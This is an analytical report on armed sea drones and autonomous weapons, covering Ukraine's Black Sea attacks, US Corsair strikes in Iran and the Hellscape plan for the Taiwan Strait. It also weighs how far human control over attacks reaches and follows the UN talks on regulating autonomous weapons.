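Ukraine's early sea drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, so a foreign supplier could decide where they worked. In September 2022, drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink switched off near the coast. He later corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to enable it. In February 2023, the president of SpaceX said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.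 Later attacks in the same waters suggest that Ukraine found a connection that worked.

Jamming adds a difficulty that grows as the boat closes in. Suppose the target carries a jammer. Its power at the boat's antenna rises with the inverse square of the distance, so it is

(10 ÷ 0.5)² = 400

times as strong at 500 metres as at 10 km. The satellite is no nearer than before, and its signal is no stronger. A satellite antenna points upwards and rejects much of what arrives from the side, which helps to explain why operators have so often kept their picture to the end. If the link does fail, however, it is likely to fail in the last minute.

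That would usually waste the boat against a moving ship. A boat that loses contact 1 km from its target at 78 km/h needs 46 seconds to reach it, and in that time a ship doing 20 knots moves about 475 metres, more than eight times the length of the Ivanovets. Developers can give the boat a second satellite service or relay its signals through an aerial drone. They can also install software that finishes the attack.

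The simplest such software locks on to a target. The operator marks a ship in the picture, the computer stores its shape and follows it from frame to frame, and the boat steers to keep it in the centre. Because a person chose the ship, this would be a semi-autonomous weapon under the American directive. The lock can jump to another vessel that passes in front, but few vessels are likely to do so within 46 seconds.

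More ambitious software is trained on images of warships and looks for anything that resembles one. A boat with this software could lose its link an hour from the target and still attack something, possibly a ship that nobody had seen when the boat left. Both kinds of software are called target recognition, and sellers have little reason to stress the difference.

In October 2025 the SSU presented an enlarged Sea Baby and said its AI-assisted targeting could tell friend from foe. This could mean a label on the operator's screen, a lock that prevents attacks on Ukrainian boats, or software that picks the target. There is no public evidence that a Ukrainian boat has itself chosen which ship to attack. But the published videos are weak evidence on this point, because a boat sends video only while its link works, so an attack completed under jamming would not appear in them.

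### Three boats at Bandar Abbas

The American attack followed the collapse of a ceasefire with Iran that had begun on 8 April 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). On 12 July, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, struck dozens of targets with jets, warships, aerial drones and, for the first time, attack sea drones, according to CENTCOM (2026).

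CENTCOM confirmed in the caption to its video *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) that three Corsairs had hit the port at Bandar Abbas naval base. The Corsair, built by the Texan company Saronic, is 24 feet (7.3 metres) long. It carries up to 1,000 pounds (450 kg) over more than 1,000 nautical miles and reaches 35 knots.

CENTCOM also called this the first American use of sea drones in combat, which is true only of modern ones. In August 1944 the US Navy assembled 54 radio-controlled landing craft filled with explosives to clear beach obstacles in southern France. Some worked as intended. One exploding boat caused heavy casualties on an American submarine chaser, and Allied warships destroyed others that veered towards friendly ships, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026).

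Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026) describes a 24-second video from Bandar Abbas in which three boats approach the shore one by one. The video then shows a view from what looks like the bow of a boat as it nears a dock holding a submarine, followed by three explosions seen from above. The submarine was a Ghadir midget, hanging from a gantry with its conning tower removed. The boats may have wrecked it, but it was already unfit to go to sea. CENTCOM said the strikes had degraded Iran's ability to attack merchant shipping, but it released no damage assessment, so the claim is unverified for this target.

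### Who or what steered the Corsairs

New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) reports, citing CENTCOM, that the boats approached from different directions "under autonomous control", but CENTCOM's published statements contain no such claim. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*, writes that the boats approached "independently", which may only mean separately. Three people steering by remote control could also have brought the boats in from different directions.

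gCaptain (2026) describes the Corsair as able to run by itself or under remote supervision, while The Jerusalem Post describes a human operator in the loop through a data link. Inside Unmanned Systems adds that the boat's software reportedly keeps it working without communications or satellite navigation. These descriptions of its general capabilities don't establish how it operated that day.

The bow footage is a better clue. The boat that filmed it blew up, so it must have sent the video by radio first, which means at least one Corsair had a working link close to the dock. An aircraft was also filming from overhead. Somebody could have been watching the final approach, and a link that carries video out can normally carry an order to turn away. This doesn't prove that anyone was controlling the boat, or that the other two boats had the same link.

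It is even unclear which unit made the decisions. New Atlas credits Task Force 59, but Inside Unmanned Systems reports that CENTCOM carried out the attack directly. The Navy was more open after a 2023 exercise in which a drone boat fired small missiles at targets. NAVCENT's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* states that a human operator ashore "made the engagement decisions". A similar statement about Bandar Abbas would reveal little to Iran. The press office may have left it out simply because it wanted to advertise a first.

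The least likely possibility is that the Corsairs picked their own target. An aircraft was in place to film the facility, so people had evidently chosen it in advance.

### The same dock, with a cruise missile

If a Tomahawk had hit that dock instead, few people would have called the attack autonomous. Planners enter the target's position and a route, and the missile navigates by satellite and by comparing the ground below with stored data. If the Corsairs followed a programmed route to a chosen dock, they did much the same thing on water, and American policy would class both weapons as semi-autonomous.

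The differences come from speed. From 100 nautical miles away, a missile at 500 knots takes 12 minutes and a boat at 35 knots takes almost three hours. In that time, a night shift may arrive at the dock or a ferry may tie up alongside. Because the planners' information is older when the boat arrives, a late check through its camera is more necessary. The boat's slowness also makes that check possible, since a commander with a link has hours to call it back.

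Unlike a missile, an attack boat must also get through other sea traffic. If there were one vessel in every 100 square nautical miles, a boat travelling 100 nautical miles would pass within a mile of about two. The approaches to Bandar Abbas, a large commercial port, are far busier. The boat's software has to avoid fishing boats even when no human needs to choose a target. If the engine fails, half a tonne of explosive may drift among other vessels. A 1907 convention bans torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. The same rule would make sense for attack boats, whether or not the convention legally covers them.

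A Corsair costs $1–1.2 million, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. That is less than a Tomahawk or a Harpoon, but many times the price of a guided glide bomb, which an American jet could have dropped on the same dock at limited risk. Iran had also apparently left the harbour without the booms and barriers that Russia now uses. A drone boat makes more sense where harbour defences are weak and air defences are strong, but the air defences here were hardly strong.

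Against a moving ship, the operator's work falls at the other end of the attack.

| | Programmed boat sent to a known building | Piloted boat chasing a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Main human decision | Before launch, with time for maps, lawyers and a second opinion | During the chase, on a video picture |
| What can change on the way | Who is in or near the building, and the traffic en route | The target's position, and which ship is in view |
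| What a broken link takes away | The chance to cancel | The ability to aim, unless software takes over |
| Likely mistake | A wrong or outdated idea of what the building is | The wrong ship |

A programmed attack on a building can involve more human judgment than a piloted attack on a ship, even if nobody touches the controls after launch. This requires good intelligence and somebody to check the target again before the boat arrives. On a piloted boat, the software makes very few decisions until the link to the operator breaks. Someone watching video of both attacks might easily misjudge which is the greater threat to human control.

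### After the first strike

In August, CENTCOM (2026) announced Task Force Falcon Strike, in which the United States and regional partners are to use one-way attack drones above, on and below the sea.

The United States has also shown that it will fight over an uncrewed boat. US forces destroyed two Iranian boats that tried to take a Saildrone in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). When Iran seized Saildrones in 2022, US forces followed, waited and got them back. The drones were much the same in 2026, but the two countries were at war, which evidently mattered more than whether anyone was aboard. In September Iran also said that it had captured an American underwater drone. CENTCOM answered that it was an older model without sensitive data or classified sonar.

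### Why the Black Sea is a poor guide to the Pacific

Rear Admiral Doug Sasse, the US Navy's assessment chief, called Ukraine's success "case alpha" in finding new ways to use robots, but said his own service could not copy it, Defense One reported. In April 2026, he said that a crew in the Black Sea can hide a boat among the trees, launch it quickly and send it a short distance to its target, whereas a boat crossing the Pacific has nothing to hide behind and may be watched the whole way.

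Sea drones would be harder to use around Taiwan than in the Black Sea if they had to travel from Guam, because an enemy would have more time to spot them. Odesa is about 160 nautical miles from Sevastopol, which a Magura cruising at 22 knots can cover in seven and a half hours, within a single winter night. Guam is about 1,450 nautical miles from Taiwan, which would take 66 hours at the same speed and is beyond the 1,000-mile range that Saronic advertises for the Corsair. If an enemy had a 3% chance of spotting a boat in any hour, the Magura would arrive unseen about 80% of the time and the boat from Guam about 13% of the time. Launching from a nearer island or from a ship would shorten the trip, but would require holding the island or risking the ship.

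A boat that sails with a carrier group does not have to make the crossing alone, but it faces Sasse's other objection. It has to keep up with the carrier, last 30 days and stay cheap, and these demands are "violently opposed". A boat that met them all would begin to look like a frigate. The Navy has already dropped high speed from the requirements for its second round of medium USVs.

Russia's position was unusual as well. Turkey closed its straits to warships in 2022, so Russia could not replace its losses with ships from other fleets, and its remaining ships had few ports to choose from. A Pacific power would have more room to move its fleet. It might also jam or destroy the satellites that the operators' video depends on, which Russia has not managed to do with Starlink.

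The missions differ too. Ukraine needed to keep an enemy fleet away from its coast, which it could do by sinking ships. The United States was blockading Iran, and shortly after the destroyer Spruance stopped a ship trying to run the blockade, Rear Admiral Derek Trinque said, "You need manned platforms for that." He also said that American sea drones in the region were there to improve awareness, not to attack. That was true in April but no longer true by July, so even an officer's accurate account of how the Navy uses its drones may soon be out of date.

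Despite doubts about copying Ukraine, Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the Navy's surface drone group, expects "thousands" of small surface drones in the Pacific by 2030. But Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research centre that works for the Navy, told Military Times that drones remain best suited to surveillance, and that there is not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in how navies use surface drones to strike. The attack by three boats on an undefended dock adds little to that evidence.

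If the boats go to the Pacific, they will spend longer out of contact than any Magura has. The Navy's Fighting Instructions of February 2026 address this with what Admiral Daryl Caudle calls "Delegated Autonomy Levels". Each level is to define what a unit, crewed or uncrewed, may do independently, based partly on how well it can sense the battle around it, work out what matters and act without waiting for headquarters. A destroyer and a seven-metre boat could in principle have the same level, though only the destroyer has a captain whom the Navy can relieve of command.

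## Massed drones in the Taiwan Strait: the Hellscape proposal

The head of US Indo-Pacific Command wants to use thousands of uncrewed boats, submersibles and aircraft at once in the Taiwan Strait, far more than the three boats that hit the dock at Bandar Abbas. People could not steer thousands of drones one by one.

Admiral Samuel Paparo described the idea at a defence conference in Singapore in June 2024. TechSpot quotes him as saying, "I want to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape." He hoped to make an invasion force miserable for a month while he prepared everything else. Taipei Times (2024) reported that the drones would be sent in as soon as the Chinese fleet began to cross the 180-kilometre strait, giving Taiwanese, American and partner forces time to assemble.

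War games suggest why Paparo wants the delay. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, published the results of 24 games in January 2023. China failed to take the island in most of them, but the United States and its allies typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The games predate Paparo's plan, so they don't show whether massed drones would reduce those losses.

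### Four belts of weapons

*Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), turns the slogan into a detailed plan that gives Taiwan the main role. Unless American troops were already on the island, American drones would need a longer range, so they would cost more and there would be fewer of them. According to Brookings, Paparo has also warned that a "pocket drone" with an hour's endurance is inadequate for some tasks in an ocean as large as the Pacific.

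| Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | How they find a ship |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, cruise missiles, armed boats and submersibles | With their own sensors |
| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, and salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones | Mines react to passing ships, and drones hunt the ships that the mines slow down |
| 5 km to the shore | Small drones, rockets and short-range missiles | Soldiers see the landing craft and aim at them |
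| The beach | Small drones, mines and anti-tank missiles | Soldiers aim the drones and missiles, and mines wait at the exits |

Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones would damage only two or three of these, or at least 33 drones per ship. They would mainly serve to make the fleet use up its interceptors. China has more than 140 major warships, so Taiwan would have to repeat such raids many times, but it would not have to sink every ship. By one estimate, China's amphibious ships can carry 19,000 troops in a single trip. Each ship would therefore have to cross several times, and disabling one for a few days would slow the whole invasion.

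Wes Hutto, who teaches at a US Air Force school, calls the plan brilliant as an operation but politically unrealistic. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, he notes that Taiwan's recent Harpoon purchase amounted to 400 missiles. That is enough for eight raids of this kind, which would damage about 80 ships if every raid did equally well. Later raids could do better as the fleet ran out of interceptors, or worse as China destroyed launchers. Hutto also doubts that Taiwan's armed forces would give up fighter jets for drones, or that a divided public would accept turning the island into an armed camp.

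The supply of drones is a more immediate obstacle. The plan calls for tens of thousands, while Taiwan makes an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small ones a year and aims to make 180,000 a year by 2028. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculated their figures for damaged ships from assumptions about reliability, and they want Taiwan to test the concept before relying on it.

### What Replicator delivered

The Pentagon launched its own programme for cheap drones, Replicator, in August 2023. The goal was to field thousands of them within 18 to 24 months, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The Congressional Research Service found that the programme had fielded hundreds by the August 2025 deadline, according to Responsible Statecraft. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

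Officials described the programme's progress more favourably. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands of drones. Its former director, T.S. Allen, said that his team had delivered hundreds and put thousands on contract, and he called this "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). But drones that are on contract and not yet delivered cannot help to delay an invasion. Supporters argue more convincingly that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys such systems.

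Several of the chosen drones repeatedly failed in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that DroneXL (2025) summarised. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different makers. Without it, a hundred drones might all attack the same ship. The Pentagon moved the programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command.

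The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum Hegseth signed on 29 June, concedes that the United States has been "slow to field these capabilities at scale". It puts one official in charge of most drone programmes and of software for swarms, though not of the Navy's medium USVs. This official has to field drones quickly, but also oversees their operational testing and decides when they are ready for mass production. Combining these roles could speed up repairs to faulty designs, or tempt the official to accept weak test results. The official has no authority over how commanders use the drones in combat.

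### China's uncrewed ships and drone carriers

China is building uncrewed vessels too. In 2018 a state shipbuilder exhibited the JARI, a boat about 15 metres long with a gun, small missiles and torpedoes. A much larger version, a 58-metre trimaran, appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. Exhibitions show what Chinese industry wants to sell, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese navy operates or how autonomous its vessels are.

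China's drone-carrying ships are further along in development. The Zhu Hai Yun, launched in 2022, is an 88-metre research vessel that can steer itself in open water and carries uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles. Its official purpose is ocean science. The Sichuan, an amphibious assault ship of more than 40,000 tonnes, began sea trials in November 2025. It has an electromagnetic catapult, which suggests that the navy intends it to launch heavy uncrewed aircraft as well as land troops.

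Wang (2024) reported that Chinese military observers responded to Paparo's plan by saying China could counter American drones with larger swarms and more advanced AI. They were outside analysts, so this is not a statement of Chinese policy. If they are right, drones in the strait would spend much of their time fighting other drones. A mistake would then often destroy only a machine, but the swarms would fill screens and radio channels with contacts that someone would have to sort.

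### Twelve seconds for each attack

Suppose that 100 drones each find a target within the same ten minutes and that two people share the work of approving attacks. The time for each decision is

600 seconds × 2 people ÷ 100 attacks = 12 seconds.

If both people had to agree to every attack, each decision would get six seconds. Even 12 seconds is only two to five seconds more than Horowitz and Kahn gave their participants to recognise an aircraft in a picture. The operator would also have to check what is next to the ship. And drones wouldn't report targets at even intervals, so some would circle and burn fuel while they waited for an answer.

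A commander has four basic ways out.

| Way out | With the same 100 drones | What the commander gives up |
|---|---|---|
| More operators | 20 people have two minutes for each attack | Staff, and any attack whose video link fails |
| Approval of target groups | Two people approve ten groups of ships, with two minutes for each | A separate look at every ship in a group |
| Limits set beforehand | One decision on area, time and ship type before launch | Knowledge of what is there when the drone attacks |
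| No approval | None | Any human judgment about the target |

A country fighting an invasion could probably spare twenty operators, although a thousand drones would need 200. Keeping a hundred video links working would be harder. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that Chinese jamming will make such links unreliable in the outer belt, where the plan calls for the most complicated weapons, so this solution would not work there.

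Approving ships in groups works better than it first appears, because drones far outnumber the ships they are likely to hit. If 100 drones are sent against ten ships, two people can study each ship for two minutes and then release all ten drones assigned to it. The drones must still receive the decision, and their software must restrict them to the ships those people chose.

Limits set beforehand work without a communications link. In the CNAS plan, armed boats follow planned routes and attack what they detect inside "kill boxes", areas of sea that a commander has marked out. Submersibles could compare a ship's sound or magnetic field with stored signatures, or let the first ship pass in case a more valuable one follows. A box with an expiry time and a list of signatures would be a fairly tight limit. But the plan sets looser limits for the outer belt, where weapons are to "engage any ship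 that they encounter" and the commander decides only where and when to attack.

The problem is much smaller near the beach. Landing craft would approach in waves of about 20 and take some ten minutes to cover the last five kilometres, so two people splitting a wave between them could spend about a minute on each craft. Soldiers can see the craft, and Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend drones that can lock on to the operator's chosen target in case of jamming. Human control would therefore be strongest in this belt, which has the cheapest drones.

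Directive 3000.09 would also apply to American drones, though it does not bind Taiwan. A drone sent against the invasion fleet might count as semi-autonomous, because a particular flotilla can be a target group, but only if the search area contained almost nothing else. A drone sent against any ship in the area would be autonomous and would normally need senior review.

### Telling a landing ship from a ferry

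China plans to use civilian ferries and cargo ships to carry much of its army, and would probably surround its best ships with militia boats and decoys. A ferry full of tanks is a lawful target and a sister ship full of passengers is not, but their hulls look the same on a drone's camera. Fishing boats would be even harder to tell apart, because some would belong to the maritime militia and others would have been caught at sea when the fighting began.

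Supporters of the plan can reply that an invasion would begin with days of missile strikes, which would drive most merchant ships away before the fleet crossed. This is a good argument for attacking late. If the drones' software classified 80% of invasion ships and 10% of civilian ships as targets, a much larger share of its targets would be civilian before the merchant ships left than after.

| | First hours of a crisis | Fleet already crossing |
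|---|---|---|
| Invasion ships in the area | 30 | 300 |
| Civilian ships in the area | 300 | 30 |
| Civilian share if drones attack any ship | 91% | 9% |
| Civilian share if drones use the software | 56% | 1% |

The ship numbers are invented, but the comparison shows how much depends on when a commander opens the box. A drone launched too early would mostly attack civilians, even with fairly good software. If the commander waits to be sure that an invasion has begun, the fleet may land troops first.

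Some civilians cannot leave the strait. About 100,000 people live in Penghu, an island group roughly 50 km off Taiwan's west coast, which puts them inside the outer belt. A boat taking families from Penghu to the main island would head towards Taiwan, as a landing craft would. A commander could leave a corridor open for such boats, but Chinese ships could use it too.

### Two accidents off California

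Tests have shown that even a few American drone boats are hard to control. In July 2025, a Saronic boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a BlackSea Technologies boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Jeans of Reuters, who obtained videos of the crash.

A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water and was rescued. A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error, including faulty communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software, according to the Reuters account in Dawn. The Navy and both companies declined to comment. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of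 a "competitive and iterative approach", The Independent reported.

Tests are meant to expose such faults, and a year later three Saronic boats reached their target at Bandar Abbas. Neither accident involved a weapon, but the towing accident is still relevant to human control because people close by could not stop the boat in time. The collision points to a risk that grows with the number of boats. Two boats form only one pair that could get in each other's way, while 100 boats form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2). Most pairs would never meet, but no test programme could cover every way they might.

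### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply robotic systems for all the armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Two weeks later Hegseth said that each service would also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

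The Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). That is more than 50 times the roughly $1 billion planned for Replicator. This much money makes a massed force more plausible, though Replicator's failures were partly technical. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, promises on its *Autonomous Warfare* page to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass" and lists automatic target recognition among its priorities.

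If the new command mainly supplies drones and trains people to use them, Paparo's headquarters would still set the rules for attacks in the strait. In April, US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, announced its own similarly named command, which is meant to run operations.

### Will speed force people out of the loop?

When he announced the command, Hegseth said that war was changing too fast for "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times. He was probably complaining about slow purchasing. Others go further and argue that if both sides use software to find targets in combat, the side that waits for a person to approve each shot will fire later and lose. On this view, each side expects the other to drop approval, so each has a reason to drop it first.

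The argument is convincing where a delay of seconds determines who survives. Ships already fire automatically at incoming missiles for that reason, and drones that intercept other drones may have to attack automatically too.

It is much weaker for attacks on an invasion fleet, because ships are slow. At 15 knots, a ship needs almost an hour and a half to cross the 40-kilometre outer belt. An attack drone flying at 180 km/h needs about 27 minutes to get from Taiwan's coast to the belt's far edge, so a 30-second decision would add only about 2% to that time. In the 12-second example, the time pressure comes from having two people approve the attacks of 100 drones, a ratio that a commander chooses long before the enemy acts.

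Jamming is a better argument than speed for removing human approval, because a broken link prevents approval even in a slow battle. Jamming has created the same pressure in Ukraine. But a commander who expects jamming can approve the fleet as a target before launch, with limits on area and time. This would keep a human decision in the attack without slowing the drones, although nobody could correct that decision later.

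Scharre, the former Pentagon official, has warned of a different danger, that two rival swarms could begin shooting at each other in a crisis. He compares it to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in share values. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but no one could halt the swarms. A country that removed human approval to avoid defeat might therefore start a war by accident.

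There is also no public evidence that China has removed human approval from attacks on ships, so each side's fears about the other may be driving the race. Some of the restraint would have to come from self-interest. Paparo wants the drones to give crewed forces time to arrive, and those forces would then have to enter the same strait. A submersible that attacks any ship it meets could sink an American destroyer, unless its permission to attack had expired or someone could still call it off.

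## What human control must mean: the United Nations talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general laws of war are the main international limits on a submersible that attacks any ship it meets. Governments have discussed such a treaty in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

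On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts at the United Nations talks adopted a text on what an agreement should contain. On 21 November, a conference gave the group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

### What the experts agreed

In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group had to write the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be a treaty or a declaration. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined the states' proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it over two and a half years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record.

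The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was still a draft. It described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. It would have prohibited the use of such weapons if they were inherently indiscriminate, or if their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by measures such as these:

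- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person;
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself;
- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The September text kept a description of autonomous weapons, restrictions on those that cannot comply with the law, and a requirement for control and human judgment. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch lists what was removed, including references to ethics, predictability, reliability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States among others. It also objects that the scope narrowed from international law in general to humanitarian law, the part that governs armed conflict. The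 scope may have narrowed less than that, because In den Bosch described the agreed requirement for control as covering all "international law applicable in armed conflict".

The rules were hard to write because no one knew whether they would be binding. The December draft said states "shall" refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some governments rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, but "should" would have made existing duties sound optional. In den Bosch therefore removed the paragraph, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and left the matter for possible later negotiations.

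The group also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel argued that the old word order encouraged people to read the phrase as requiring continuous human control, according to another transcript of the same session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Britain said that human mechanisms were only part of the controls that compliance might require. On that view, software that keeps a vessel's missiles within a marked area is a form of control, provided that a person judged where to draw the area. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both "control" and "judgment".

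### Where governments disagree

Russia told the September meeting that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control helps to ensure lawful use but wants each state to choose what form that control takes, which would let a government endorse human control in Geneva without changing any of its weapons.

The United States also opposes binding rules. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). It later objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", arguing that the term was new, that humanitarian law did not require it and that states interpreted such phrases differently. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* adds that Washington wanted the experts to spell out existing legal requirements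 and practical measures instead. The complaint about differing interpretations was fair. In September 2026 Canada treated the measures in the text as options that depend on context, while the Red Cross called them a minimum and Bangladesh wanted clear obligations.

Turkey, which builds armed USVs, joined the consensus but recorded its own reading of the text. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. It read the paragraph on mission parameters as still permitting autonomous functions that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". This reading would cover a USV that steers itself and defends itself with a gun, but other states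 do not have to accept it.

China's position is less clear. It told the September meeting that it supported the continued development of rules within the convention and a new mandate that everybody could accept. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among 40 countries that favoured new law, though China wanted that law to cover only the use of these weapons. A Chinese working paper from 2022 described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, a ban would not cover weapons that can be switched off.

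The Red Cross wants a binding treaty. It argues that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but it does not ask for a person to operate every weapon directly. This position largely answers an objection from Singapore's delegate, who pointed out that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence when a threat is seconds away. A captain who switches on a short-range gun for ten minutes, after checking that no friendly aircraft are near, has controlled much of its effect without approving each shot.

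The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends two stricter rules: states should ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature". A frigate meets that definition wherever it goes, but a civilian ferry doesn't, because only its use can make it a military objective. The second rule would protect ferries that are still carrying passengers, but it would also stop Taiwan from sending autonomous drones against ferries full of Chinese tanks, which a person who knew what was aboard could lawfully attack.

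*Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, argues that people can be held responsible only if they have meaningful control, which requires users to understand how the weapon works. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 parties, and that share, about 55%, would have been enough to open negotiations under a majority vote.

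### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle any of the remaining disputes. It wanted a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

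The seven did not get the negotiations they wanted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reported. The United States wanted the next phase to last five years, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a reposted German news report, but the parties settled on two. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol, A News reported.

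Those who call the result a failure can point out that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, said the conference was "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The meeting did not even complete its routine business, because Russia used the consensus rule to stall the five-yearly review of how states carry out the existing protocols.

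Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Their view is defensible if the outcome is compared with that of the previous Review Conference. In 2021 the parties gave the experts ten days to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. They have now told the group to elaborate an instrument, starting from an agreed text. Germany, which says it is ready to negotiate a binding protocol, told the German reporters that it could also support another mandate if there were consensus for it.

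The November decision is better than another open-ended discussion, but it leaves the main obstacle, the consensus rule, in place. The governments that refused to "negotiate" can use that rule to block a binding protocol in 2028. A post published by West Point's Lieber Institute argues that the experts' final report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law. Repeating the law has some value when governments disagree about how it applies, but it would give a navy that already claims to follow the law little reason to change its plans. The US Navy expects its first new medium USVs in 2027, before the experts have to finish.

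States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as they did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to the German report's headline, 163 states want a ban, which goes further than the Red Cross's account of the resolution. A treaty outside the convention could be stronger because no single state could veto it. But the United States, Russia and China might all stay out, and governments can leave a treaty when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the landmine ban after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

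### Four standards for the same order

"Meaningful human control" concerns the quality of a person's involvement in an attack. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", lets that involvement vary more with the weapon and the situation. The experts' phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines wording from both, which helped governments with different aims discuss the same text.

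Some writers prefer the term "meaningful human command", and Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, set out a version of the idea in a 2023 paper of that name. She compares a commander's instructions with an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. The commander would deliberate beforehand, with lawyers and technical advice, and record what the weapon may do when nobody can decide in time. The comparison is useful for weapons that lose contact, but a commander's directive puts at risk other people who have not agreed to it, whereas a patient mainly risks his or her own life.

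To see where the standards differ, suppose on Monday a commander authorises a USV to attack any frigate of a certain class inside a marked area until Wednesday. An hour later, jamming cuts the link.

| Standard | What it asks for | Would the order pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Knowledge, limits and the power to intervene | Probably not, because the commander can neither see the targets nor stop an attack |
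| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Judgment suited to the weapon and situation | Possibly, if senior officials had approved the weapon |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Enough of both to keep the effects lawful | In empty ocean perhaps, in a busy strait probably not |
| Meaningful human command | Informed instructions given beforehand | Probably, if they covered a lost link |

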